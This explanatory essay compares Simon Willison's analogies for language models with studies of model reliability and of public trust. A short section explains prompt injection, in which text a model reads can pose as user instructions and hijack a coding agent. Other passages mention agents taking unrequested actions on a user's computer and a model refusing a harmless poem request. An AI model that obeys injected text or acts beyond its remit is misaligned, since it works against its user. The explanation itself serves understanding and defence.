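The results of coding agents have become easier to predict, but the steps they take to reach them have become harder to predict. In the same talk, Willison said that coding agents had gone from often making mistakes to being reliable enough for daily use with the models of November 2025. Only the result matters with a calculator, because its internal steps affect nothing else. An agent's steps can include editing files and opening programs on its user's computer, and the user may care about those even if the agent succeeds in removing the scrollbar.

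One reply to Bucci is that Willison was giving advice on how to use language models, not describing what they are. His wording partly supports this, since he says he *likes to think of* them this way and calls the idea a "framing". Advice can be good even if the comparison behind it is loose. But Willison also says that users need an accurate mental model of how language models work and where they go wrong, and he offers the metaphor to help them build one. The metaphor partly fails at this if it leads readers to conclude that language models are predictable.

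*Is the 'Calculator for Words' analogy useful for communicating about LLMs?* (2024) weighs Willison's case against Bucci's and finds the metaphor effective at discouraging people from treating prompts as search queries, but weak at conveying how to use a model well. It proposes "maps of no territory" instead, after a Jorge Luis Borges story about a map as large as the country it shows. The paper's assessment looks different now that Willison has dropped the warning about search, which was the part it praised.

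Willison's 2023 advice to have a model work from supplied facts holds up better in the scrollbar story than the paper's verdict suggests. He provided the screenshot and the source code, and much of the agent's strange behaviour was a way of getting more facts into its prompt. It measured the text box because it could not have learned from its training how wide the box was on his screen. The agent was following his advice, except that it collected these further facts itself without being told how.

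### A single right answer

Seven times eight has one correct answer, 56, but "Summarise this report" has many acceptable answers, which can differ in length, order and emphasis. It is also harder to tell whether two answers agree. Two calculators agree if they show the same digits, but Tan and colleagues couldn't simply compare strings of text, so they counted two replies as the same if each implied the other.

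Baio's objection is less serious for much of the work Willison recommended, because a model that repeated itself exactly would be less useful there. Someone who asks for a title and dislikes the first suggestions wants different ones on the second try.

The lack of a single answer also makes errors harder to find. Anyone can check 7 × 8 = 56 by dividing 56 by 8, but no one can check a summary by reconstructing the report from it. A reader can look up a suspicious sentence in the original. But if the summary omits the report's main reservation, there is no suspicious sentence to look up, and only someone who has read the report will notice. The grounding scores suggest that a careful user still has to read the report, even though the summary was meant to save that work.

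People miss wrong answers on calculators too. CSIRO Double Helix's *do you trust your calculator too much* describes an American experiment in which researchers gave students a calculator that produced wrong answers. When students calculated the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942, it showed 60 instead of 52. Only about one in five of the 120 students noticed anything wrong. Calculations are easy to check because they have a single right answer, but people still have to check them.

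Code falls somewhere between arithmetic and summaries in how easily it can be checked. Many different changes might remove a scrollbar, but anyone can see on the screen whether it has gone, so Willison could judge that fix without reading every line the agent wrote. He had to play his game to find out whether it was fun, because he had no comparable test for that.

### Instructions and data

A calculator has separate keys for numbers and operations, so entering a number can never make it multiply. A language model receives the user's instructions and the supplied text as one sequence of tokens, and it can confuse the two. If a pasted article or a web page contains an instruction, the model may follow it as if the user had written it. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit this. The danger is greatest when the text comes from a stranger and the model can act on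 what it reads, as a coding agent can. Willison predicted a disaster in 2026 in which attackers would hijack coding agents and cause real economic damage, but he said in September that this hadn't really happened. About 40 of the 277 sessions at the conference where he was speaking dealt with agent security or sandboxing, which limits what an agent can reach.

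## The metaphor beside Willison's other analogies

The calculator is one of many comparisons Willison has tried. In August 2025 he wrote that he loves "collecting questionable analogies for LLMs" (Willison, 2025), and he had long known that they could mislead. On 5 April 2023, three days after the calculator post, he linked to *Blinded by Analogies*, in which the business professor Ethan Mollick argued that many analogies for AI were hurting people's understanding of it (Willison, 2023). Willison kept making them. Some of his analogies explain how a model works, and others are advice on what to ask it, how far to trust it or how to supervise it.

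### How the model works

In his August 2023 talk, Willison began with the iPhone keyboard, which suggested "breakfast" after he typed "I enjoy eating". He told the audience that this was a tiny language model and that the large ones also just predict the next word. The comparison explains why a model can write a false sentence as easily as a true one, but nobody could have guessed from a phone keyboard that GPT-3 would be able to summarize articles.

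To describe that surprise, Willison also said in the talk that it felt as if aliens had landed three years earlier, handed over a USB stick and left, and people had been poking at it ever since. GPT-3 had been out for two years before researchers reported the "Let's think step by step" trick. The model's makers knew how they had trained it, but people still had to experiment to find out what it could do.

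He also called a language model a function, meaning code that takes an input and returns an output, but one that "fights back". When he asked Llama 2 for a poem about a porcupine going to National Harbor, the place in Maryland where he was speaking, it returned an objection that National Harbor has no natural habitat for porcupines. He got the poem by adding a standing instruction, "You are a poet". This is the closest of his analogies to the calculator, but it corrects that metaphor on one point. Unlike a calculator, a language model may return an objection instead of an answer.

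Willison (2024), in *Imitation Intelligence, my keynote for PyCon US 2024*, proposed replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "imitation intelligence", and illustrated the new name with an old riddle. A surgeon says "I can't operate on this boy, he's my son", but the boy's father is someone else. The answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Riley Goodside, known for experiments with prompts, rewrote the riddle so that the surgeon was "emphatically male" and was the boy's father, which left no puzzle. GPT-4o still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. Willison's explanation was that the model had seen thousands of copies of the original riddle and couldn't avoid repeating its answer.

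### Imitation and new mathematics

That September he turned the phrase into a rule about what to ask a model. If the training data includes examples of how to do something, the model can probably help with it. The training data doesn't contain a cure for cancer, so Willison (2024), in *Notes from my appearance on the Software Misadventures Podcast*, concluded that a model wouldn't come up with a new one "just out of nothing".

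New mathematics is a good test of this rule, because no training text can contain a proof that nobody has found. In March, Willison (2026) quoted the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had spent several weeks on an open problem before learning that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved it. Knuth wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a particular function. An unreleased Claude model failed to prove it but improved a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of zeros that satisfy it. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis while working with Claude. Willison quoted Alpöge's remark that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

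Knuth's quotation doesn't show how much help Claude had, and Alpöge worked alongside Claude, so Anthropic's algorithm for 3-SAT is a cleaner test. 3-SAT is a logic problem with *n* variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". The task is to find out whether any assignment meets all the conditions. Trying every assignment takes up to $2^n$ steps, about a billion for 30 variables. Better methods existed, but their running time still grew exponentially, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis held that no method could avoid this in the worst case. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) reported the refutation.

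The new algorithm takes $2^{o(n)}$ steps, so the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. If the exponent were *n*/10, every ten extra variables would double the running time, however large the problem. With the new algorithm, the average number of extra variables needed to double the time eventually passes ten, or any other fixed number. According to *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. The proof is also written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

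Willison's rule fails here. Claude couldn't have found this algorithm in its training data, and much published work assumed that no such algorithm existed. A model that only repeated its training data would have repeated that assumption, as GPT-4o repeated the answer to the riddle.

The paper has 92 references, so one could argue that the algorithm drew on earlier work and that Claude may have imitated how mathematicians work instead of copying their results. But if imitation includes finding things that no mathematician has found, a user can no longer tell from the phrase what a model won't be able to do. The cancer example is still open, because success with proofs doesn't establish success with cures. A computer can check a proof, but a cure has to work in patients.

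By November 2026 Willison was describing a different limit. He said on a podcast, "The one thing I don't think agents have is agency", by which he meant deciding what to change about the world and why.

### What to ask it

In August 2023, Willison suggested that a model could probably answer a question if a friend who had just read the relevant Wikipedia article could. That test turned out to be too generous. His lossy encyclopedia analogy, published on 29 August 2025, is a better guide because it allows for lost detail. Willison wrote that a language model has a huge array of facts compressed into it, with some loss, and credited Chiang, whose blurry JPEG analogy made the same point. He added that the skill is to develop a feel for which questions need detail that the compression may have lost.

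A Hacker News commenter had prompted the idea by asking why a language model couldn't set up a project in Zephyr, an operating system for small devices, on a Raspberry Pi Pico board with the driver for an ST7789 display. Each of these parts has its own documentation, but a correct set-up depends on the exact names and settings for that combination. Willison called this "more of a lossless encyclopedia question".

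The encyclopedia analogy includes the store of facts that the calculator metaphor omits, and it fits the evidence on recall better. GPT-5 answered about half of the SimpleQA Verified questions without tools, which would be impossible for a program that held no facts. But Willison advised the commenter to give the model a correct example and to treat it as "a tool that can act on facts presented to it". An encyclopedia can't apply information that someone gives it. The encyclopedia analogy explains why the request fails, but for the remedy Willison returned to the calculator metaphor without naming it.

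In the 2024 keynote, he had similarly said he would rather call the technology "Transformative AI" than "Generative AI". He argued that the most interesting uses start by feeding in a large amount of text, and that they are less likely to produce hallucinations, "though not completely unlikely". He also complained that these sophisticated systems "can't do maths". His solution was to give the model access to a real calculator, so that it could multiply the population of France by 352.

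### How far to trust it and how to supervise it

The weird intern analogy is about working with a model over several attempts. On the 2024 podcast, Willison described an intern who has memorized the documentation for every programming language, is "a wild conspiracy theorist", and always believes they are right. The supervisor can send the work back without guilt, and saying "Do better" is often enough.

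In an example from the keynote, Willison gave ChatGPT a file of line segments that made up the boundary of the Adirondack Park in New York State and asked for a single shape. The first attempt was a triangle. The second had a correct eastern edge and a scribble across the rest. He then suggested sorting the segments first, and the third attempt was right, about three and a half minutes after he started.

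Willison doesn't always catch language models' mistakes. He once reported a bug in GitHub Actions, a service that runs programmers' tests, then realized the fault was in test code Claude had written for him. The code involved Python and the database SQLite, which he calls his bread and butter.

In October 2024 Willison (2024) wrote about Drew Breunig's division of AI uses into gods, interns and cogs. Gods would replace people altogether, interns do work that somebody reviews, and cogs are small components reliable enough to run without review, such as the speech transcription program Whisper. Willison said he got most of his value from interns. A pocket calculator is plainly a cog. Willison thought that extracting structured data from text, one of the jobs he had listed for a calculator for words, might also be a cog. Summarizing, another job on that list, still needs review, as an intern's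 work does.

The supervision can be very close. In *Here's how I use LLMs to help me write code*, Willison (2025) describes dictating a function to his "digital intern" in detail, including the function's name, its inputs and the errors it should report. Claude took 15 seconds to write it, and he estimated that he would have needed about 15 minutes. He works this way on production code. His favourite mental model at the time for coding with language models in general was an over-confident pair programming assistant.

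In a passage that Willison (2024) quoted that November, Mollick argued that the intern analogy had become limiting because it leads people to use AI in very constrained ways, although the best models were already "likely much better than any intern you would hire, but also weirder". He suggested thinking of AI as an infinitely patient new coworker who forgets everything between conversations. Two years later, Willison's podcast interview included the topic "The job is management now", which suggests that the work had by then gone beyond what an intern would do.

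The Research Goblin, from 6 September 2025, is Willison's name for GPT-5 with search. He calls it "very industrious, not quite human and not entirely trustworthy", and says that its employer has to be able to outwit it. When he asked it to compare the supermarkets Aldi and Lidl, he got ten paragraphs on market share, price surveys and loyalty schemes, though he only wanted to know whether one was fancier. During the search about the quay in Exeter, it offered to draft an email to an archivist, and he was glad that it couldn't send one. Thinking of the model as a goblin, and not only as an intern, reminds a supervisor to look for unwanted work as well as mistakes. This is better preparation for the agent that opened browser windows on Willison's computer to investigate a scrollbar.

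### Four requests

The table shows what a user might expect from each analogy, with a verdict in brackets.

| Request | Calculator | Weird intern | Lossy encyclopedia | Research Goblin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a pasted contract | A dependable summary (too hopeful) | A draft to check (right) | Little guidance | A thorough job, to check (mostly right) |
| State an obscure date from memory | No answer (too gloomy) | A confident answer, perhaps wrong (often right) | A detail that may be lost (right) | It will go and look (wrong without search) |
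| Answer the same question with search | A good answer if the right page is in the prompt (right) | Legwork to check (right) | No improvement (wrong) | A persistent search that usually succeeds (right) |
| Write the Zephyr set-up code | It needs a correct example (right) | It knows the manuals (too hopeful) | It needs a correct example (right) | It will find an example (right if it can search) |

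The calculator metaphor is most tempting for a task like reviewing a contract, because the user supplies the text and the job is language work. Willison sometimes pastes in terms of service and asks whether anything looks "a bit dodgy". He calls this a terrible idea, since he has no legal training and couldn't tell a good reply from a bad one, and he would never base a serious decision on it. His intern analogy makes this problem clearer, because an intern has a supervisor, who needs to know the subject to judge the work.

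The analogies imply different responses to a question about an obscure date, and the models also respond differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined most of the questions in Epoch AI's test, so the overconfident intern analogy describes it poorly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always answered. The encyclopedia analogy stops being useful when a model can search, because it describes only what the model kept from training.

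The intern analogy works worst for the Zephyr request. Willison describes the intern as having memorized all the documentation, so a user who believed this would ask for the code and expect it to work. The calculator and encyclopedia analogies both lead the user to supply an example. A model with search may be able to find an example itself, as o4-mini did in April 2025 when it looked up Google's new library, but someone still has to connect the display and check whether it lights up.

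### The cost of human-like comparisons

The intern analogy compares a model to a person, and Willison had objected in 2023 to software that pretends to be one. He told his audience that he hated it when chatbots offered opinions: "You're a matrix of numbers, you do not have opinions!" He quoted *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which warned of extreme harms from applications that believably mimic humans. His remedy was to ask chatbots to answer in the voice of a sentient cheesecake, and he also found those answers easier to remember.

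Jeff Triplett challenged Willison about the intern analogy on social media in October 2024. Triplett feared that the label would help kill off internships, especially paid ones, and suggested putting "supervised" before some term for AI instead. Willison answered that he usually says "weird intern" to make clear that AI doesn't replace a human intern, and that "intern" is useful because it conveys "the need for close supervision" and some coaching. He wasn't convinced that AI was ending junior jobs, and thought that over-hiring during the pandemic might explain the weak job market.

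His two positions are compatible. A chatbot that says "in my opinion" may mislead someone about what they are talking to, whereas Willison knows that his intern is a language model. But he has identified another problem with treating a model like a person. In the March 2025 post, he points out that a human colleague who made up a nonexistent software library would lose everyone's trust at once, and warns readers not to judge a model the same way, because a model can make that mistake and still be useful. Anyone who takes the intern analogy literally will judge the model as they would the colleague. The goblin analogy avoids some of this problem because few people have firm expectations about how a goblin's mistakes relate to its abilities.

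### What the public compares AI to

The best evidence on metaphors and trust comes from a survey reported in *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from the one that ran the FACTS tests. The researchers recruited about 1,000 Americans a month between May 2023 and August 2024, with some months missing, for a total of 12,933. Each participant completed the sentence "AI is like…", gave a reason, and then answered questions about trust in AI and willingness to use it. The researchers used clustering software and hand sorting to identify 20 common metaphors among the 11,790 valid answers.

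Tools, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife, were among the most common metaphors at 10%, the same share as a brain. A search engine followed at 9%, an assistant at 8%, and a library or encyclopedia at 5%. One participant came close to Willison's idea with "a very smart scientific calculator with access to the internet" that still needs input to give accurate output. Another pictured an encyclopedia of "all the existing information in the universe", a belief Willison uses the word "lossy" to correct.

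Human-like metaphors became 34% more common over the period. People compared AI more often to an assistant, a teacher or a friend, and less often to a computer or a search engine. The researchers also used language models to score how warm, competent and human-like each metaphor made AI seem.

People's age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphors explained another 3%, and adding the three scores explained a further 6%. Warmth and competence were much stronger predictors than human-likeness. People who compared AI to a god or a brain trusted it more than others did, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less.

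When Cheng and colleagues looked at the metaphors without the scores, "assistant", "friend" and "teacher" were associated with higher trust, but so was "library". Object metaphors can therefore accompany high trust too. Comparing a model to an encyclopedia that people imagine as complete may be riskier than comparing it to an intern whose work they expect to check.

The survey can't show that a metaphor changes how much someone trusts AI. People who already trust it may choose more favourable comparisons, and everyone answered the metaphor question first, which may have influenced their later answers. Metaphors can change opinions on other subjects. In experiments the researchers cite, people who read about crime as a "virus" were more likely to favour rehabilitation over punishment than people who read about it as a "beast". A similar experiment could test Willison's analogies by giving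 some users the calculator analogy and others the intern analogy, then counting the errors each group missed.
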